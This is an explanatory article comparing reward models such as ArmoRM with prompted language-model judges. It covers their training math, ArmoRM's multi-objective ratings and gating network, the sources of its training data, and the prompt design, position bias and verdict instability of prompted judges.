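# Reward models such as ArmoRM as judges of AI answers, compared with prompted language models

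## What are reward models and prompted judges, and what are they used for?

Reward models and prompted judges are AI systems that assess the answers of other AI systems. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce many different answers to the same request. Its developers need to know which are good, both to train the model and to find out what the training achieved. Developers train a reward model on preferences or ratings, and it outputs a number for how good an answer to a prompt is. A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to compare or grade answers, with no training for that task. Researchers also call this second approach "LLM-as-a-judge".

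A judge gets a prompt and two or more answers, and has to put the right answer ahead. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for judges, includes a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The correct answer goes through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene, which is right because every angle is below 90° and no two are equal. A wrong answer picks out 80° as the largest angle and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and they call a prompt with one of each a preference pair. The judge doesn't see these labels.

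Sometimes a short program can check an answer, and developers can then train on the result without a judge. This works less often than one might expect. Malik and colleagues went through every item by hand even for their mathematics questions, because software was unreliable at extracting the final answers. Many requests have no correct answer to extract. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question people can answer only with a preference.

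Collecting preferences from people is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling the roughly 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 preference mixture, a public training set, would cost at least $270,000 with people and less than $2,700 with an AI model. In some kinds of training, the model also writes new answers throughout, so nobody can label them in advance. Paul Christiano and colleagues faced this problem with game-playing agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and aimed to ask the human overseer as few questions as possible. Human feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions could be enough, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential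 Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). A learned model of the person's preferences supplied the feedback on the other actions.

That learned model is an external judge, meaning it is separate from the language model being trained, which is usually called the policy.

### How the judges differ

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The model takes a prompt and one answer as input, and the layer turns its internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, such as 2.4. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls reward models that output only numbers "discriminative". One example it lists is ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built to rate answers on several named qualities (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective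 Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

A prompted judge produces text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a question and two answers. They told it to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, explain its comparison, and finish with a fixed code for "A", "B" or "tie". In one case, the user wanted three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot repeated phrases about the money supply, while the other covered interest rates, inflation and employment. In a few sentences, GPT-4 criticised the first answer as repetitive and chose the second.

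A generative reward model falls between these two. It is a language model that developers have trained to judge, and it writes out an assessment before its verdict. *RRC* (2026) classifies reward models by their output: generative models produce their reward signal in natural language, while discriminative ones produce a score directly. Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as expert models for judging, are early examples of the generative kind. Usage varies, and Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. The narrower sense, which covers only models trained to judge, is more useful in a comparison, because a good result for such a model is weak evidence about a general model that has only the instructions.

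Reward models can depend on prompted judges for their training data. Malik and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on the Tülu 3 mixture, whose labels came from GPT-4o acting as a prompted judge. Such a reward model learns to imitate the judge and may well pick up its mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. On that view, the kind of errors a reward model makes depends heavily on whether people or an AI labelled its training data.

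Judges also differ in how many answers they take at once. Pointwise judging scores each answer alone, pairwise judging compares two, and listwise judging ranks a whole set. A standard reward model is pointwise. A prompted judge can be pointwise or pairwise, depending on its instructions, and Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 16 answers need only 16 pointwise scores but form 120 pairs. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

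Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can also give different results. In an example from the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet may not pick A when it sees them together. Pairwise verdicts can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Fixed numerical scores always give a consistent order, which makes them convenient for ranking. But this also means they can't represent circular preferences, and human preferences are sometimes circular, according to several studies cited by Wang and colleagues.

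### From scores to preferences: the Bradley-Terry model

Most preference data records only which of two answers somebody preferred, while a reward model has to produce a number for each. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

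P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the correct triangle answer scores 2.4 and the wrong one 1.4. The difference is 1, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%. A Bradley-Terry score therefore means little by itself and has no natural zero.

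Training runs the formula in the other direction. The developers know which answer was chosen, and they adjust the model's weights to make that choice more probable. For one preference pair the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect on its weights. Lambert notes that developers most often train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped.

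The method discards information about how much better one answer is than the other. Wang and colleagues point out that if raters first graded answers from 1 to 5, a pair graded 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair graded 3 and 2. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep some of this information by subtracting a margin inside the loss, so that a clearly better answer had to outscore the other by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at larger scale. Multi-objective reward models address the problem more thoroughly by predicting a rating for each named quality, or "objective", and then combining the ratings.

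### Four uses of a judge

The first use is to label preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the pairs without running a reward model during training. DPO takes the Bradley-Terry loss and puts a different quantity in place of the score:

implied score = β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under a frozen reference model)

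The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. Lowering the loss makes the policy favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the reference model does. The judge decides before training which answer is chosen and which is rejected. In the iterative form of DPO that Wang and colleagues describe, the partly trained policy writes new answers between rounds, an external reward model labels them, and training resumes on the new pairs. Some developers build the pairs without a judge. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers.

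In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes an answer to a prompt, the judge scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, optimizing it too far leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the original model.

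Reward models suit reinforcement learning because it requires a number for every answer. Prompted judges are also used, with rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt. A language model grades the answer against the rubric, and the grade is used as the reward. Lambert gives an example rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include using engaging language.

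Best-of-N selection uses a judge to choose among a policy's answers without changing its weights. The system samples N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A pairwise judge can instead choose the answer through a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers. Lambert connects related techniques with the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then train the policy on the selected answers, typically after sampling 10 to 30 or more for each prompt.

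Developers also use judges to evaluate finished models. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench for this purpose. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay. Most have no reference answer, so older automatic measures, which count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, are of little help. A prompted judge can compare two chatbots' answers directly. A judge's mistake during evaluation can mislead the people who decide which model to release, though it doesn't affect any model's weights. A developer who uses the same judge for training and evaluation will have trouble seeing that judge's faults.

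### A short history

In the 2017 work on game-playing agents, people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one they preferred, a model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's predictions. Researchers soon applied the same method to text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human evaluators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a summary was the better one, then used PPO to train the policy on its scores. OpenAI used much the same method in 2022 for InstructGPT, with labellers ranking four to nine answers per prompt, and said that ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in how it collected the data.

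Training on AI labels began in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model chose which of two answers better fitted a written principle. Prompted judges became common from 2023, once GPT-4 was available. In June of that year, Zheng and colleagues published what they described as the first systematic study of the approach. Evaluation sets that use prompted judges, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, came into wide use, and many developers then began using such judges instead of reward models to create preference data.

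Some reward models rate an answer on several qualities and then combine the ratings into one score. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of AI-generated ratings, graded each answer separately on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score. NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, also from 2023, trained models to predict several ratings at once. Developers typically added such ratings up with the same weights for every prompt, which Wang and colleagues considered crude. Their model ArmoRM, released in June 2024, predicts ratings for 19 objectives and uses a small gating network to set the weights for each prompt.

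## How does ArmoRM score an answer?

ArmoRM is short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. "Absolute" refers to the training data, in which each answer has its own grades instead of only a label such as "chosen" or "rejected". To score an answer, ArmoRM first uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to turn the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers. A linear layer converts the list into 19 ratings for objectives such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, and a correction lowers the ratings of verbose answers. A gating network then uses only the prompt to give each objective a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

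### Predicting the ratings

ArmoRM is built on a language model, called the backbone, with the Llama-3 8B architecture. Wang and colleagues took the backbone's weights from a Bradley-Terry reward model that Hanze Dong and colleagues had trained on preference pairs. They kept these weights frozen during their own training. For each prompt and answer, the backbone outputs its internal representation of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers written here as f(prompt, answer).

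The new linear layer has one row of weights, w_i, for each of the 19 objectives:

predicted rating_i = w_i · f(prompt, answer)

Training fits these rows to the grades in the data by least squares:

(1) minimise the average of Σ (predicted rating_i − given rating_i)²

A prediction of 0.6 for an answer graded 0.8 therefore adds 0.04 to the loss. Wang and colleagues fitted only the linear layer, although their published equation also adjusts the backbone's weights. Fitting only this layer took very little compute. They ran the backbone over the data, saved its outputs, and solved a standard linear regression on a CPU. The layer has about 78,000 weights, compared with 8 billion in the backbone.

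The grades came from eight datasets with different scales. HelpSteer grades run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback grades from 1 to 10, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all grades linearly to between 0 and 1. The safety labels "safe" and "unsafe" became 1 and 0. Most answers had grades from only one dataset. An answer from HelpSteer, for example, has five grades but none for honesty or safety, so the sum in equation 1 skips missing grades.

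Wang and colleagues kept similar objectives from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback separate because different judges had graded them with different instructions. Both datasets grade helpfulness, and HelpSteer's "correctness" is close to UltraFeedback's "truthfulness". ArmoRM therefore predicts two helpfulness ratings, the one human graders would give and the one GPT-4 would give.

### The verbosity penalty

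Most of the 19 ratings turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity. A weighted sum with only positive weights would inherit this, and wordy answers would tend to win. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity rating from each objective:

(2) adjusted rating_i = rating_i − λ_i × verbosity rating

Each objective has its own penalty λ_i, chosen so that

(3) correlation(adjusted rating_i, verbosity rating) = 0

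Wang and colleagues measured correlation with verbosity using Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the ratings instead of their values. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the slope of a regression line that predicts the objective from verbosity. They computed the correlation over the answers in UltraFeedback, so the penalties are the same for every prompt. The penalties remove the correlation across that dataset as a whole, but ArmoRM may still favour long answers on particular kinds of prompt.

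In the HelpSteer family of datasets, verbosity means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, not the length of the answer. A 200-word answer to a yes-or-no question is probably verbose, even though a 1,000-word answer to a request for an essay may not be.

### The gating network

The 19 adjusted ratings still have to become one number. Wang and colleagues reason that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, but that it matters little for help with a mathematics problem. Their gating network therefore sets the weights separately for each prompt:

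(4) score = Σ g_i(prompt) × adjusted rating_i, where every g_i ≥ 0 and the g_i sum to 1

They call this a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate distributes the work among specialised parts of a network. In ArmoRM, the "experts" are the 19 ratings. The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's representation of the last token of the prompt. Obtaining this input takes no extra computation, because the backbone processes text from left to right and computes it on the way to the answer.

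The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so all answers to one prompt get the same weights. This keeps their scores comparable, but it may cause problems when a harmless-looking prompt gets a dangerous answer, because the gate may have given safety a low weight.

No dataset records what the right weights are, so the gate learns them from preference pairs. Wang and colleagues froze both the backbone and the linear layer and trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss:

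(5) loss = −log σ(β × (score of chosen − score of rejected))

The extra factor β is needed because the scores lie close together. Most ratings are between 0 and 1, and the gate's weights average them, so even a clearly better answer may score only 0.1 higher. With β = 1, that difference would give it just a 52% probability of being preferred. Wang and colleagues started β at 100 and let training adjust it. β does not affect which answer scores higher.

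The roughly one million pairs came from ten datasets. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about ten passes through the data, whereas reward models are usually trained for one. According to Wang and colleagues, it still took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card because they had saved the backbone's outputs in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose ArmoRM had only three objectives, and its linear layer gave two answers these invented ratings:

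| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Answer B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Suppose also that the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7, correctness 0.3 and verbosity nothing. Without the penalty, A wins narrowly:

A: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.740
B: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.715

Now let the verbosity penalty be 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness. A's helpfulness falls to 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.53 and its correctness to 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.42. B is less verbose and loses less, ending at 0.58 and 0.67. The order reverses:

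A: 0.7 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.497
B: 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.607

Leaving the first two ratings unchanged and giving verbosity a weight of −(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2) = −0.27 produces the same result. The net weight on verbosity is therefore usually negative, even though the gate's own weights never are.

The gate can change the winner too. Without the penalty, A leads only when helpfulness has more than 60% of the weight. If the prompt were a factual question and the gate gave correctness a weight of 0.8, B would win 0.740 to 0.640 with the same ratings.

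The public page where Wang and colleagues released the model includes an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The answer is a bare list that starts with "Nicely, Beautifully, Handsome" and contains "Stunning" twice. Human graders had given it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM's predictions, converted back to that scale, were 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. All five were lower than the human scores but in roughly the same order.

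The weights in this case are stranger. The largest, 0.20, was for code complexity, which measures how fast and efficient a program is, even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. Verbosity had a net weight of −0.11, as expected from the penalty, and UltraFeedback's instruction following had 0.08. Equation 5 doesn't require the weights to make sense to a person, since the loss depends only on whether the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.

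### Who supplied the ratings?

People graded two of the eight datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated answers on five attributes, following written definitions of each rating level. For the 30,000-item version of *BeaverTails* (2023), crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and then labelled the pair safe or unsafe.

Prompted judges graded most of the rest. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers and generated the graded examples for Prometheus, a dataset built to train a generative reward model. The five coding objectives come from *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), subtitled "An LLM-as-a-Judge Dataset". Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, had GPT-4 use UltraFeedback's instructions to rate conversations from the Capybara dataset.

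Argilla's OpenOrca data is built from pairs in which the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always assumed to be the better one. Argilla thought this assumption was often wrong, so it had an OpenAI model rate the pairs again. The model was a version of GPT-4, according to Featherless' *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, a page about a chatbot trained on the result. Argilla also used its software for labelling with language models to make its small mathematics dataset.

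| Dataset | Rated examples | Objectives | Who rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | people |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety | people |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | a prompted judge |
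| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | JudgeLM score | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) | a language model |

Language models thus supplied the ratings for 13 of the 19 objectives and about 89% of the rated examples. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and ArmoRM is largely distilled from prompted language-model judges. Its "honesty" score predicts the grade GPT-4 would have given for honesty under UltraFeedback's instructions. If GPT-4 was too generous to confident-sounding answers, even the best possible fit to equation 1 would be too generous to them.

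ArmoRM learned from people as well as from GPT-4. Its backbone was trained on preference pairs before any of these ratings were used, and the gate's training pairs come from more mixed sources than the ratings do. About 60% of the pairs come from AI-labelled datasets such as UltraFeedback. The rest include human choices between chatbot answers, votes on Reddit and human checks of mathematical reasoning. The penalty also depends on a human-graded objective, HelpSteer's verbosity. So a comparison between ArmoRM and GPT-4 is partly a comparison between a model and one of the sources it learned from.

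Human grades have problems too, because annotators often disagree. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. Clearer guidelines raised these to 0.71 and 0.39, and dropping the most disputed answers raised them to 0.79 and 0.43. People evidently agree much less about what makes an answer coherent than about what makes it helpful. Each safety label that ArmoRM learned from came from one crowdworker. In the larger version of BeaverTails, where several people labelled each item, they agreed on whether it was safe about 82% of the time.

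### Compared with simpler reward models

An ordinary reward model also applies a linear layer to the backbone's output, but the layer has a single row of weights. That row is a direction in the space of representations, and an answer scores higher the further it lies along the direction. Putting equations 2 and 4 together shows that ArmoRM does nearly the same thing:

score = u(prompt) · f(prompt, answer), where u(prompt) = Σ g_i(prompt) × (w_i − λ_i × w_verbosity)

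For any one prompt, ArmoRM is a linear reward model with the direction u, but u changes from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inside of reward models, uses the average of the 19 rows when it needs a single direction for ArmoRM. Its documentation warns that treating any one direction as the model's true one would be misleading.

Fixed-weight multi-attribute models fall between these two designs. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, predict the same five attributes as HelpSteer and add them up with weights that are the same for every prompt. If the weights favour detailed answers, they favour them for a yes-or-no question as much as for an essay request. But anyone can read the five weights once and know how much each attribute counts relative to the others, whereas ArmoRM's weights have to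 be looked up for each prompt.

NVIDIA trained its model on roughly 20,000 answers, all graded by people, while ArmoRM's 585,000 rated examples came mostly from language models. ArmoRM combined a small backbone with cheap, plentiful ratings, and it came within half a point of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model on the benchmark its developers used.

### Which part made the difference?

In the first version of their paper (June 2024), Wang and colleagues compared the finished ArmoRM only with other models. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. They credited the improvement to both the multi-objective design and the gate, but this single comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

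The conference version, published in November, adds a test of the gate. Wang and colleagues replaced it with 19 fixed weights, learned in the same setup, and kept the verbosity penalty. The score dropped from 89.0 to 84.9, so the gate accounts for about 4 of the 5.4 points that ArmoRM gained over its backbone. Nearly all of the drop came from reasoning and a set of deliberately difficult chat questions. Accuracy on ordinary chat was slightly better with fixed weights.

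The backbone was frozen throughout, so these gains can't come from a better representation of the answers. The Bradley-Terry model's internal numbers already contained the information needed to pick the right answer more often, but its single fixed direction didn't capture it.

The remaining 1.3 points reflect the combined effect of several changes. The fixed-weight version differs from the original Bradley-Terry model in its regression on ratings, its verbosity penalty and the pairs used to learn its weights. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown and could even be negative. They also did not try a gate over 19 unnamed directions learned directly from preference pairs. Without that test, it is hard to tell whether the named ratings helped accuracy or whether any 19 reasonably varied directions would have done as well.

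Better evidence on the regression comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both grades and preferences for the same prompts and answers, so that they could compare the two kinds of training fairly. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
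| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with clearer preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |

Most of these differences are too small to show much about which method is better. But the extra attributes brought no visible gain in accuracy, and the best results came from using grades and preferences together. A final adjustment raised the last model, which outputs a single score, to 94.1. ArmoRM also uses both kinds of data, but in a different order. Its backbone was trained on preferences first, then its linear layer on grades, and then its gate on preferences again.

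### Later designs

Several later models keep ArmoRM's basic plan and change one part of it. According to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B predicts a normal distribution for each attribute's rating instead of one number. It can therefore represent a correctness rating that is probably 3 but might well be 1. It then combines the attributes with a gate based on ArmoRM's.

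Li (2025), writing for RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, replaced the gate with a decision tree. As in ArmoRM, a linear layer on a frozen reward model predicts the ratings. The new model rates two answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes and subtracts one set of ratings from the other. The tree then applies up to three tests to the differences, starting with whether one answer is more helpful by a small margin. Each end point of the tree gives a probability that the first answer is better.

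A person can follow such a tree by hand, which is hardly possible with a gate that has millions of weights. However, the tree compares answers without scoring them, so it can't directly replace ArmoRM in reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each answer. It is also coarse, because three yes-or-no questions lead to at most eight different probabilities. Even so, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the model it was built on. As with ArmoRM's first results, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new ratings from that of the tree.

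Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, changed the order of training. Their model, SMORM, has two linear layers on one backbone, one for a single preference score and one for the attributes. Both train at the same time, and the backbone trains with them:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs + squared error on attribute ratings

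A reward model can be trained jointly on preference pairs and attribute ratings, even if the two come from different prompts. Users can then take the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both. Joint training mainly improved the attribute scores. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the attribute layer scored 66.0 on RewardBench when trained alone and 79.9 when trained jointly. Rated data is scarce, but the backbone seems to learn distinctions from the plentiful preference pairs, which the attribute layer can then use. ArmoRM may have benefited similarly from starting with a Bradley-Terry backbone.

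Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They assume, among other things, that attribute ratings tend to rise with the preference score. They then prove that

average attribute rating ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high preference score thus guarantees a certain minimum for the attributes. The guarantee is weak for comparing two answers, though. The answer with the higher preference score has the higher minimum, but its actual attribute ratings can still be lower, especially if ε is large.

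An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with a gate added matched ArmoRM's average score on RewardBench after training on about one-sixteenth as much data. Joint training is probably only part of the reason, because SMORM also started from the newer Llama 3.1 and its preference pairs came from a different collection.

Another change is to count fewer objectives at once. ArmoRM's gate ends in a softmax, a function that always gives every objective at least a little weight, so all 19 ratings and their errors enter each score. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a reward model for answers about images whose gate picks a few relevant qualities for each instruction and ignores the others. Accuracy was highest with three active qualities and declined as more were added, and removing the gate made the model worse. Like ArmoRM's own test, these results favour weights that depend on the prompt, but they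 suggest that 19 objectives at a time may be too many. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also pursues sparsity, to build reward models that can be adapted to individual users.

URM, Li's model and the 8-billion-parameter SMORM all learned five attributes from HelpSteer2, which people graded, instead of using ArmoRM's mixture of eight datasets. Their attribute ratings are therefore not distilled from GPT-4, although Zhang and colleagues also trained other versions of SMORM on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The three models lack ArmoRM's separate objectives for safety, honesty and code, which leaves developers fewer ratings to inspect or adjust.

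## How does a prompted model judge answers, and what changes its verdict?

ArmoRM's standards for a good answer are fixed once it is trained. A prompted judge's standards come partly from its general training and partly from written instructions, which anyone can change quickly. To get a verdict, a program pastes the question and the answers into a template, sends the text to a language model, and searches the reply for a choice or a score.

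### One judgement, step by step

Microsoft used a prompted judge to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model released in December 2024. One round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers. To make these pairs, Microsoft collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself and had GPT-4o compare them (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*).

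Their template opens with a one-sentence task, to judge which reply is better, followed by the conversation and the replies. GPT-4o then fills in a form, in this order:

1. the faults of each reply, and whether each fault comes from a misunderstanding, a logical error, a factual error or the style
2. a discussion of the replies' strengths, weaknesses and main differences
3. a rating from 1 to 5 for each reply's accuracy
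4. the same for style
5. the same for level of detail

GPT-4o lists a reply's faults before it rates accuracy. This order matters because each word a language model writes depends on the text before it, so the list can influence the ratings. If the ratings came first, the list could only justify numbers that GPT-4o had already given. The instructions also tell GPT-4o not to count a reply's length or brevity as a fault unless the question asked for a particular level of detail.

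The form has no field for the winner, which a program works out from the ratings. Abdin and colleagues used two rules. For about 532,000 pairs, the reply with the higher accuracy rating became the chosen one, and for about 266,000 it was the reply with the higher average of all three ratings. The rules can disagree. Suppose GPT-4o gave these invented ratings to two answers to the triangle question from the first section:

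| | Accuracy | Style | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse answer | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Wrong but polished answer | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |

The accuracy rule picks the correct answer and the average picks the wrong one. The average works like a reward model with three objectives and the same weights for every prompt, a design that ArmoRM's gate was meant to improve on.

### Rating answers separately or comparing them

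Phi-4's judge sees both replies and rates each one. Malik and colleagues tried two simpler methods on RewardBench 2, where each question has one correct answer and usually three wrong ones. In the first, the judge saw all four answers and picked the best. In the second, it saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The separate ratings often tied because judges tend to give most reasonable answers a 7 or an 8. Malik and colleagues gave half a point when the correct answer tied with one other for first place, and for each judge they reported the result from whichever method worked better. Ties are much rarer with a reward model like ArmoRM, whose scores aren't limited to whole numbers.

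Comparing answers side by side avoids this problem but creates another, since the order of the answers can affect the verdict. The usual remedy is to ask twice, as in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Its judge sees each pair in both orders and each time chooses one of five verdicts, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) converts these verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averages them. If an answer wins slightly in one order (+1) and ties in the other (0), it gets 0.5. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the two verdicts cancel out and the answers tie.

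Judging each pair again with the answers swapped doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order instead avoids the extra calls and evens out position bias over many pairs, but it doesn't correct any single verdict.

### Having the judge answer the question first

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it never worked out the right one. Zheng and colleagues wrote one template for mathematics and reasoning questions that has the judge solve the problem itself first, and another that supplies a reference answer. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) includes the Arena-Hard instructions, which have the judge write its own answer to every prompt, compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes. The judge then considers whether the candidates are helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative.

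The AlpacaEval prompt is much simpler. In the version *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, the judge outputs only a label for the better answer, with no explanation and no option to call a tie.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried both prompts on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Guessing would score 0.50:

| Judge | Arena-Hard prompt | AlpacaEval prompt |
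|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.59 |

ArmoRM scored 0.61 on the same pairs, so each of these models scored above or below ArmoRM depending on the prompt. An accuracy figure for a prompted judge therefore means little unless the prompt is known.

Most of Claude's gain came from questions where working out the answer helps. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was 0.86 with the Arena-Hard prompt and 0.63 with AlpacaEval's, but on coding problems it was 0.54 and 0.52. The prompt also mattered less when Frick and colleagues compared the judges' choices with people's votes on chatbot answers. Claude agreed with the voters 67.3% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 65.3% with AlpacaEval's, while Llama did about one percentage point better with AlpacaEval's. The two prompts differ in several ways, so these results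 can't show how much the judge's own answer contributed.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, gave several models the same questions to solve and to judge. Models that solved more questions also judged better on average, but they still picked the wrong answer on 15% to 35% of the questions they had solved correctly, depending on the model. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for every model. They attribute the gap between solving and judging to models getting worse at solving problems when asked to judge. Asking the judge for a solution first should therefore help, but only if the solution is right and the judge uses it.

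### How stable is a verdict?

Yorke tested how much verdicts change when the answers stay the same. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. Yorke set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In theory, the model should then give the same output every time it gets the same input.

When Yorke reran the standard instructions unchanged, the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score was similar across three runs, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. This much noise is tolerable when comparing two models, but it is a bigger problem when each verdict becomes a training label.

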